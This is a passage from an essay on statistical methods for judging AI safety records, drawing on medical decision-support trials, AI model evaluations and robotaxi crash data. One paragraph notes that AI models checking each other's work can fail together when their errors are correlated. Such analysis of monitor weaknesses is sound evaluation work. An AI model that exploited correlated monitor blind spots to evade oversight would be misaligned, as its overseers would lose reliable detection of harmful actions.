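If a record counts only one kind of error, a system can look better by making more of the other kind. It can avoid every missed case by flagging everybody, or every false alarm by flagging nobody. Incident records probably lean towards missed cases, because the death of a patient who was sent home is more newsworthy than an unnecessary scan. A developer could therefore get a clean record by making the system flag more people.

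The remedy is to weigh the errors by their cost. The AI missed 45 fewer cases than the radiologists and raised 173 more false alarms. If a missed case is *w* times as bad as a false alarm, the two are equally good when:

**45w = 173, so w ≈ 3.8**

The AI is better if a missed case is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm, which is likely for a dangerous but treatable disease.

The same weight determines when a system that estimates probabilities should raise an alarm. For a patient with probability *p* of being sick, the expected cost of staying silent is *p* × *w*, and the expected cost of an alarm is 1 − *p*. An alarm is worthwhile when:

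**p > 1 / (1 + w)**

If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for keeping a patient is a 1% risk. Someone who accepts that weighting should approve of sending home patients whose risk is below 1% and expect some of them to come to harm.

False alarms can also cause missed cases. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI tool that Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, developed to warn clinicians about possible mistakes. Early versions flagged gaps in the patient's history too often. Penda made the warnings less sensitive because clinicians who see too many alerts start to ignore them, including the important ones.

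Medical advice can similarly fail through errors of *commission*, which recommend something harmful, or errors of *omission*, which leave out something the patient needs. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. In results from 2026, the advice could cause severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The test also included an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing. This adviser would have a perfect record if only errors of commission were counted, but doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases.

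Wu and colleagues combined the errors into one score, weighting mild, moderate and severe errors 1, 8 and 24. They chose these weights because the ranking of systems stayed stable under them, so a severe error isn't necessarily 24 times as bad for a patient as a mild one. An evaluator who needs weights for a deployment decision should get them from the people who would bear the harm.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

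All these methods assume that somebody knows the right answer. A heart attack is fairly easy to confirm, but whether a doctor should have ordered another blood test may remain a matter of opinion.

At Penda, pairs of physicians independently reviewed 1,387 visits. The physicians had trained for the task and had agreed examples of each rating, but their agreement on whether a visit contained an error was only modestly better than chance (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29).

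Random disagreement among reviewers tends to make real differences between an AI system and people look smaller. In an invented example, clinicians make errors in 40% of visits without an AI tool and 30% with it. Reviewers detect 70% of the errors but also find fault with 20% of the sound visits. They will report errors in 40% of visits without the tool and 35% with it, so a true reduction of a quarter will look like one of an eighth.

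Using several reviewers helps, but the result depends on how the evaluator combines their votes. In the next invented example, each reviewer independently recognises 80% of severe errors and wrongly calls 10% of lesser problems severe.

| Rule | Severe errors recognised | Lesser problems called severe |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

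A majority of reviewers is less likely than a single reviewer to exaggerate an error's severity or to miss a severe error. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates exaggeration but misses half of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if three physicians agreed, which lowers their figures for severe harm. However, their automatic grader often counted advice as missing when an answer implied it without stating it, which raises the figures.

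Automatic graders do better with narrow questions. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which language models that scored answers on an absolute scale hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was about 0.04). Wu and colleagues instead had their grader check whether an answer contained particular actions that specialists had already rated. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (kappa of 0.80 and 0.78, respectively).

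Reviewers can judge whether a decision was reasonable given the information available at the time, without knowing the outcome or whether a person or an AI made it. The evaluator can then reveal the outcome and ask whether the diagnosis was correct and whether a better decision would have prevented the harm.

The answer to that last question can greatly change an estimate. In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had physicians review 111 deaths in American veterans' hospitals. The reviewers rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable, and 6% as probably or definitely preventable. After accounting for how ill the patients already were and how much the reviewers varied, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived for three months or more in good cognitive health with the best care.

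Asking reviewers for the probability that the harm was avoidable is therefore better than asking for a yes or no. Ten deaths that each had a 10% chance of being avoidable add up to one expected avoidable death. A yes-or-no count would give ten if it included every "possibly preventable" death, or none if it included only the probably preventable ones.

The same difficulty affects estimates of how often doctors misdiagnose. In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (2023), David Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables about 795,000 Americans a year, with a plausible range of 598,000 to just over a million. They multiplied the number of people who get various dangerous diseases by rates of error and harm from earlier studies, so the total depends on how reviewers in those studies defined an error and judged what harm it caused.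 A fair comparison of AI with doctors therefore needs the same cases and the same reviewers for both.

### Fewer errors, but no measurable benefit to patients

The Penda study came close to this ideal across almost 40,000 real visits to 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda's patients mostly see *clinical officers*, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians AI Consult, a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checked the notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, but the clinician made every decision. A panel of 108 physicians then reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

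| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These results, from the last seven weeks of the study, imply that reviewers found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it. By this panel's standards, human clinicians evidently had much room for improvement.

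Several features of the study make the size of the effect uncertain. During those seven weeks, Penda coached the clinicians who had AI Consult and showed them how they ranked in acting on its warnings. In the month before the coaching began, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were much smaller and could have been due to chance. The results therefore measure the tool and the coaching together. The reviewers also saw only the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the measured improvement may have come from better notes rather than better care. OpenAI funded the study, selected the reviewers and took part in the analysis.

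Patients in the AI group did not clearly fare better. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients had answered. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care. They were less likely to seek help elsewhere after a visit in which a reviewer thought they had received inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than after one with only appropriate medicine (12.3%).

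One patient in each group died after AI Consult had generated red warnings. One patient's clinician didn't have the tool, and the other's may not have seen the warnings. Korom and colleagues judge both deaths potentially preventable. But they made that judgment knowing that the patients had died, and nearly half of all visits triggered a red warning at the start of the study. A red warning before a death is therefore weak evidence that following it would have saved the patient.

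*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger test of patient outcomes in 16 Penda clinics. The trial randomly assigned clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. According to the medical reference service epocrates, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, not a significant difference. Hospital admissions and deaths were also similar. Reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had the tool again preferred those clinicians' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans.

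The trial does not rule out an effect of AI Consult on patients. With two equal groups, and ignoring that each clinician saw many patients, the result is compatible with anything from a fall in treatment failure of about 0.4 percentage points to a rise of about 0.8. Most patients in primary care recover within two weeks, even after a mistake, so a large reduction in errors might prevent few treatment failures. Some benefits, such as fewer unnecessary antibiotics, might not appear in a two-week count. Still, an evaluator should not assume that a 13% reduction in treatment errors means a 13% reduction in harm.

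Individual successes should be interpreted as cautiously as individual failures. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. Her account shows that the tool can help, but a trial is needed to find out how often it does and whether it leaves other patients worse off.

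### AI and physicians on the same cases

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 American physicians, who each wrote plans for six of the cases used to test the AI systems. They could use ordinary references but no AI for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two, and anything for the other two. The same grader scored the physicians and the AI systems by combining *precision*, the share of recommended actions that were appropriate, with *recall*, the share of appropriate actions that the plan included. Actions with more serious consequences counted for more in both measures.

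Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than leading AI models did alone. Many left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or GPT-5.4 actually did. The physicians therefore knew useful things that the AI had left out.

The study is strong evidence that AI can write more complete advice than generalist physicians on this kind of question. It is weaker evidence that patients would be safer, because it measured potential harm in written plans that no patient followed. Language models also generated the list of possible actions that specialists rated. This may have favoured AI by including actions that language models tend to mention, although physicians checked every item. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which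 a busy physician might handle in conversation without writing them down. The cases were mostly puzzling but not urgent, so the results may not apply to emergencies or routine visits.

### Scoring the evaluator

Evaluators also make uncertain judgements, which can be scored in the same way as those of the systems they judge. Instead of a vague verdict such as "The system appears safe", an evaluator should give a forecast that can be checked, such as "There is an 85% chance that the number of serious events among the next 5,000 patients sent home will be less than 1.2 times the expected number". The evaluator should also state who will count the events and when, and record the evidence behind the estimate before the results arrive. Later reviewers can then judge the verdict by what the evaluator knew at the time.

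Suppose someone who had read the 2025 Penda study gave an 80% chance that the next trial would find a significant fall in treatment failure. The trial found none, so the forecast's Brier score would be (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecast of 30% would have scored 0.09. One bad score doesn't show that 80% was a foolish estimate, just as one death doesn't show that a doctor made a poor decision.

A series of verdicts is more informative than a single one. If an evaluator was 90% confident in each of 20 separate verdicts and only 13 were right, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a well-calibrated evaluator would do that badly in only about one in 400 such series. Until the record improves, people should treat that evaluator's "90%" as closer to 65%.

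## Drawing conclusions from few incidents or none

The most serious failures are usually the rarest, so an evaluator often has to judge a system from two or three incidents, or from none. A record without incidents is stronger evidence of safety when it is longer.

### What zero incidents rule out

Suppose an AI agent completes 300 test runs without doing anything harmful (an invented example). If it fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, the evaluator looks for the rate at which a record this clean would come up only 5% of the time:

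**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

**n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3**

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

**p ≈ 3 / n**

If a system completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 300 clean runs, the upper bound is about 3/300, or 1%. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level takes about 30,000 clean runs.

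The 1% is an upper bound rather than an estimate. The agent's true failure rate may be far lower, but 300 runs are too few to show it. The "95%" describes the method rather than this particular agent. Evaluators who used the rule repeatedly would set the bound too low at most 5% of the time.

The rule fails if someone chooses the 300 runs after seeing the results. Suppose a developer restarts the count after every failure and publishes the first streak of 300 runs without one. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so the developer would need about 20 attempts on average. The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2% after 300 runs with no recorded failures.

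### Intervals for small counts

Once incidents occur, the evaluator needs a *confidence interval*, a range produced by a method that covers the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples. If incidents happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows the *Poisson distribution*. When the expected number is μ, the chance of exactly *k* incidents is:

**e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!**

Suppose a system has two incidents in a million uses. The 95% interval for μ, the expected number of incidents in a million uses, runs from 0.242 to 7.22. If μ were 0.242, two or more incidents would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 7.22, two or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The two incidents are therefore compatible with a thirtyfold range of rates.

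| Incidents observed | 95% interval for the expected number | Upper end / lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | – |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 30 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 7 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 1.5 |

Dividing both ends of an interval by the exposure converts them to rates. The first row has 3.7 instead of the rule of three's 3 because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

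A common shortcut is to take the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root. For 30 incidents this gives 19.3 to 40.7, which is close enough to the exact interval. For two it gives −0.8 to 4.8, which includes impossible negative rates and has an upper limit about a third too low. None of these intervals allows for unreported incidents or a wrong exposure figure, so the real uncertainty is greater.

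### Comparing two rates

To judge whether an AI is safer than people, an evaluator has to compare two uncertain rates. Suppose the AI has 3 incidents in 2 million uses and people have 12 in 3 million. The rates are 1.5 and 4 per million, so the rate ratio is 0.375.

The *conditional binomial test* takes the total of 15 incidents as given and calculates how likely each split between the AI and humans would be if their incident rates were equal. The AI accounts for 2 million of the 5 million uses, so each incident would have a 40% chance of being the AI's. The chance that the AI would have 3 or fewer of the 15 is about 9%. Luck could therefore explain the gap, even though the AI's observed rate is less than half the human rate.

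The same method gives an interval of about 0.07 to 1.4 for the rate ratio. The AI could be anywhere from almost fifteen times as safe as people to 40% more dangerous. Summarizing this as "no significant difference" would mislead many readers into thinking that the two are equally safe.

An evaluator needs about 72 incidents, 24 from the AI and 48 from people, to have an 80% chance of detecting that an AI's incident rate is half the human rate. This assumes equal exposure on both sides and the usual 5% significance threshold. If the human rate is 4 incidents per million uses, each side needs 12 million uses. If years of records have already established the human rate almost exactly, about 6 million uses of the AI are enough. A much smaller study will usually be inconclusive even when the AI is twice as safe.

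### When failures come in clusters

All these calculations assume that failures are independent, but AI failures often are not. A chatbot that accepts a false premise early in a conversation may repeat the mistake in every later reply. An agent that misreads its instructions may take ten harmful actions in one run.

The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. If each cluster contains *m* observations:

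**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation**

The correlation measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than outcomes from different clusters) to 1 (identical). Suppose an evaluator checks 20,000 replies from 1,000 conversations, 20 replies in each, and the correlation is 0.3 (invented figures):

**design effect = 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7**

**effective sample = 20,000 / 6.7 ≈ 3,000**

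If none of the replies is harmful, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% instead of 0.015%. This is only a rough correction, and the correlation cannot be estimated from a record without failures. Counting whole conversations is safer, and gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of conversations that contain a harmful reply.

Failures can also come in bursts over a series of tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model such a series with two unknowns, the overall chance that a test fails and the chance that a test fails if the one before it did. For example, an agent might fail 1% of tests overall but 90% of those that follow a failure (invented figures). Bursts must start as often as they end, so the chance of failing straight after a success is 0.01 × 0.1 / 0.99, or about 0.1%. The agent would then have a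 73% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, compared with 5% if failures were independent. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence would take nearly 3,000 clean tests.

Runs of the same model version form the largest cluster. A million of these runs provide a lot of evidence about that version, but they are closer to a single observation when used to predict how safe the next version will be.

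Researchers who test language models have begun to allow for clustering. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing a standard error beneath each score, and the number of clusters beside the number of questions. It found that allowing for clustering could more than triple the standard error on two popular tests. Tripling the standard error corresponds to a design effect of nine, so 9,000 clustered questions would carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

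The same paper relies on the *central limit theorem*, according to which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this method for tests with thousands of questions but object to it for tests with fewer than a few hundred, because it usually makes their error bars much too small. If an agent has no failures in 50 tests, the bell-curve method gives a failure rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero, while the rule of three allows a rate of up to 6%. With one failure in 50, the bell-curve interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, and an exact one from 0.05% to 10.6%. Since safety evaluators care most about rare failures, they should use exact or Bayesian intervals by default.

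### Adding prior knowledge

A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about the rate before seeing the data, and updates it to a *posterior*. For incident rates, a convenient prior is the *gamma distribution*, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its density at a rate λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). The Poisson probability of *k* incidents in exposure *E* is proportional to λᵏ × e^(−Eλ). Multiplying the two gives:

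**λ^(a + k − 1) × e^(−(b + E)λ)**

This is another gamma distribution, with *a* + *k* in place of *a* and *b* + *E* in place of *b*. Its mean is:

**posterior mean = (a + k) / (b + E)**

The prior therefore works like an earlier record of *a* incidents in *b* units of exposure. The next table combines three invented priors with a short record and a long one, both with an observed rate of 2 per million.

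| Prior, as an earlier record | Prior mean per million | After 2 incidents in 1 million uses | After 200 incidents in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 incident in 1 million | 1 | 1.5 | 1.99 |
| 10 incidents in 10 million | 1 | 1.1 | 1.91 |
| 10 incidents in 1 million | 10 | 6.0 | 2.08 |

After two incidents, the three evaluators' estimates differ more than fivefold, only because the evaluators started with different beliefs. Their estimates nearly agree after 200 incidents.

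Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, applied this analysis to software that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. For an observer with no prior knowledge (*a* = 1, *b* = 0), the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is:

**t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

If all failure rates are treated as equally likely beforehand, then after 1,000 clean hours there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean. After *t*₀ clean hours, the same prior gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/*t*₀, which is the rule of three. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million clean hours must have had almost all of that confidence before the test.

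*Conservative Bayesian inference* limits how much an evaluator must assume. Few people can honestly specify a full prior, the distribution of their beliefs before testing, but an engineer may be able to defend one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this system meets its design goal". *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that filling in the rest of the prior for convenience risks "dangerously unsound reasoning" when failures are few. The evaluator instead considers every prior consistent with the statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system. Earlier versions of the method handled only failure-free tests, such as those of nuclear protection software. The 2019 paper and its successor, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), extend it to records that contain failures, because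 AI systems fail in operation.

In an invented example, the design goal is a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000, and the evaluator wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The most pessimistic prior puts all the engineer's confidence, θ, at exactly 1 in 100,000. It puts the rest only just above 1 in 10,000, where a system that misses the target is hardest to catch. After *n* clean runs:

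**confidence = θe^(−n/100,000) / [θe^(−n/100,000) + (1 − θ)e^(−n/10,000)]**

| Prior confidence in the design goal | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The rule of three would require 30,000. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing needed for driverless cars to a feasible amount. But the last row shows that a sufficiently confident engineer would need no testing at all. The method protects against careless assumptions about the shape of the prior, but not against an engineer who is 90% confident when they should be 50% confident.

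### Borrowing from other places and versions

An evaluator with a short record from one city may have longer ones from others. Insurers combine such records by *credibility weighting*:

**estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate**

**Z = own exposure / (own exposure + K)**

*K* is large when chance variation within each city is large compared with the real differences between cities. A city with little exposure gets an estimate close to the average, while a city with a long record gets one close to its own rate.

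Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, calculated these weights for Waymo's robotaxis in four American cities. They ranged from 0.12 in Austin to 0.46 in Phoenix, which implies that a city needs about 56 million miles before its own record counts for half of its estimate. Austin's own rate was 10.2 crashes per million miles and the average was 5.6, so its estimate was 6.1.

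That is a strong correction for a city with 74 crashes. If crashes were independent, the 95% interval for Austin would be about 8 to 13 per million, well above the corrected rate of 6.1. Jang's weights are lower than a Poisson calculation would give because he measured the variation between quarters and software versions within each city and treated all of it as noise. The real differences between cities are also hard to estimate from only four of them. An insurer who sets prices for many cities may accept some error in each, but a regulator in Austin should look at Austin's own record before trusting the average.

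Borrowing is least reliable when conditions change. Jang also forecast crash rates for three cities without a usable record, giving more weight to cities with similar streets and traffic. The 95% interval for Miami ran from 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles. The central forecasts for Miami, Boston and Denver were all about 1 per million, although none of the four cities with usable records had a rate below 2.9. The forecasts are probably lower because the forecasting formula leaves out the effect of the software version. In Jang's model, the version involved in about 99% of the crashes raises the rate about sixfold.

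Weighting cities by the similarity of their traffic did not predict a left-out city better than treating all the cities alike, though Jang estimates that detecting an advantage would take about twelve cities. Traffic similarity may also be the wrong basis for weighting, because human crash data contain little about failures peculiar to machines, such as confusion at roadworks.

A software update raises the same difficulty, since it may fix one fault and introduce another. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent conservative Bayesian work that uses evidence from before a software change to assess the new version, on the assumption that the change was an improvement. That assumption needs evidence from outside the old record, such as results from running both versions on the same test cases.

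### How much testing very low rates require

In 2016, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a widely cited calculation of how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. The rule of three gives the distance that a fleet would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher:

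**n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles**

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Fleets have grown, and Waymo's fleet passed 200 million miles in February 2026.

Even a fleet much safer than human drivers might fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the required distances for fleets that have some failures.

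| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

That precision requires 96 deaths, which a fleet as safe as human drivers would have in 8.8 billion miles. The required distance grows quickly as the difference to be detected shrinks, and detecting a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. All these figures are too low because they were calculated as if the human rate were known exactly and never changed.

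Aviation sets stricter targets, commonly requiring the most critical systems in airliners to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a thousand aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would run for 114 years before any of them failed.

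They then examined two ways around this. The first is to extrapolate from the bugs engineers have already fixed. In one program, the failure probability fell from 98% per input to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, so engineers can be confident in the repaired program only after another long run without failures.

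The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes on difficult inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing can reveal this tendency when failures are common, but it can't rule it out at the level of reliability aviation needs, because a joint failure that happened once in ten million hours would probably not appear in a century of testing.

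This argument applies to AI models that check one another's work. If two models each miss 1% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, the pair would miss 1 in 10,000. If the models were trained on similar data and tend to fail on the same cases, the pair could miss almost 1%.

However, the limits on what testing can show depend on the claim, the system, the evidence and the confidence required. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini maintain that their conclusion still holds, but reject the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit. In 1993 they had already mentioned robotic surgery as a task at which people fail so often that a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk. Testing an AI against a 5% human error rate takes hundreds or thousands of cases, not billions. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of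 Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

### Near misses, simulation and proof

When serious failures are too rare to count, an evaluator can count something more common. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a mailing-list reply to the RAND study, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, which would reduce the test distance needed to about a million miles. Bishop reasoned that seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from killing anyone when a computer is driving. In the same discussion, Thomas (2016) added the condition that the driverless fleet must meet the same range and frequency of driving conditions as the human one.

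Bishop's proposal also assumes that a crash is about as likely to be fatal whoever drives. By RAND's figures, American drivers had about 174 reported crashes for every death. If a driverless fleet halved the number of crashes but each was three times as likely to kill, deaths would rise by 50%. Deaths are too rare to check this assumption directly without the large amount of driving the proposal was meant to avoid. An evaluator can partly test it with injuries of increasing severity, which are rarer than crashes but more common than deaths. If the fleet's advantage shrinks as severity rises, its crash rate is a poor guide to its death rate.

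Near misses, such as a car braking just in time or a person stopping an agent before it deletes a database, are even more common, but their link to harm is weaker. A cautious car may brake hard more often and crash less, and better monitoring will reveal more near misses even if the danger hasn't changed. A near-miss rate supports a safety claim only if it has risen and fallen with serious harm in earlier data from similar systems.

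**Simulation** can supply exposure that would take decades on the road. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reconstructed fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017 and simulated how its software would have driven in most of them. Replaying human drivers' crashes can show which ones the software would avoid, but it can't give the software's total crash rate because it leaves out crashes that only the software would cause. The simulation must also correctly predict how other drivers and pedestrians would have reacted.

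Cheap computing has made huge numbers of tests possible, but Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that this leaves doubt about the test equipment and the method for judging whether each answer is correct. For example, if a simulator leaves out the conditions behind half of all failures, a billion clean runs provide no evidence about that half. Butler and Finelli calculated that fast testing can work for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, about 1.3 years of testing could show that it meets their aviation target. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at the same speed would take over a million years.

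**Proof and design evidence** can support a safety claim without a count of failures. If an engineer is 99% sure that a component has no dangerous fault, she is at least 99% sure that its failure rate is below any limit, however small. No feasible amount of testing can support such a claim. But the argument works only if the proof is correct and the mathematical description it covers matches the real component and its surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting evidence on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

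Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it. Nobody designs large neural networks that way, so proof is more promising for a simple safeguard around the AI, such as a speed limiter or a rule that blocks certain commands. Such a proof covers only the harms that the safeguard prevents.

A good development process is weaker evidence than a proof. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a process has succeeded in all *n* projects that used it, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next project will succeed is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 92%, so there is still an 8% chance that the new system will miss its target.

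Another option is to make a smaller claim and extend it as evidence arrives. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes a method called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a fleet starts small and each period of safe operation supports a prediction about a limited period ahead. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a million hours without failure could be 95% confident of about 53,000 more. This assumes that the software and its surroundings stay the same, so an update or a move to a new city would require fresh evidence.

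## Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Robotaxis are the easiest AI systems to compare with people. American companies must report robotaxi crashes to the federal government, and one of them, Waymo, also publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used both records to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by insurers, paid for and published the study. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer *police-reportable crashes* per mile than human drivers, meaning crashes serious enough that an ordinary driver would typically report them to the police.

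### Why the raw crash reports mislead

Since 2021, a federal Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order was meant mainly to find defects. Until June 2025 it covered any physical contact, so the files include a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report a crash only if somebody is hurt or the damage passes a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Many don't report even then. A federal study estimated that more than half of American crashes in 2019, and about a third of those that caused injuries, went unreported to police.

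Teoh and colleagues therefore had to cut the federal files down to crashes that would have entered the human records too.

| What remained after each step | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports filed, July 2021 to December 2024 | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Police-reportable, or possibly so | 159 |
| Involving Waymo | 89 |
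| Involving Waymo with no human driver in the car | 64 |

In the fourth step, they read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They always counted a crash in which an airbag deployed, and usually didn't count one in which a person complained of pain but left the scene. They judged 80 crashes clearly reportable and 79 possibly so, and kept both groups.

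Counting only reportable crashes reverses the result. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, while people had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Comparing these rates directly would make the cars look 83% worse than people. With only the 64 reportable crashes, Waymo's rate is 1.28 per million miles.

At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes. To reach that number, Teoh and colleagues would have to have wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 crashes they rejected. Some reports mention police involvement, which allows a rough check of their judgements. Across all companies, police involvement was mentioned for 16% of the rejected crashes, 42% of the possible ones and 68% of the clear ones. Applying those shares to Waymo's driverless crashes gives about 83 with police involvement, or 1.65 per million miles. That is 59% below the human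 rate, a somewhat smaller advantage than the published one.

Another error comes from confusing the number of crashes with the number of vehicles in them. Waymo points out that the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That comes to 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so a fleet as safe as the average driver would look more than 70% worse if its record were compared with the crash rate. The IIHS study counts vehicles for both driverless cars and human drivers.

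The order also doesn't require companies to report mileage. Cruise had 41 reportable crashes in driverless operation, but the study doesn't give a crash rate for the company. California's mileage rule has no national equivalent, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* describes Waymo as the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues want the regulator to require mileage by month and location. They think reading every crash description will be unsustainable as fleets grow.

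### The result by city

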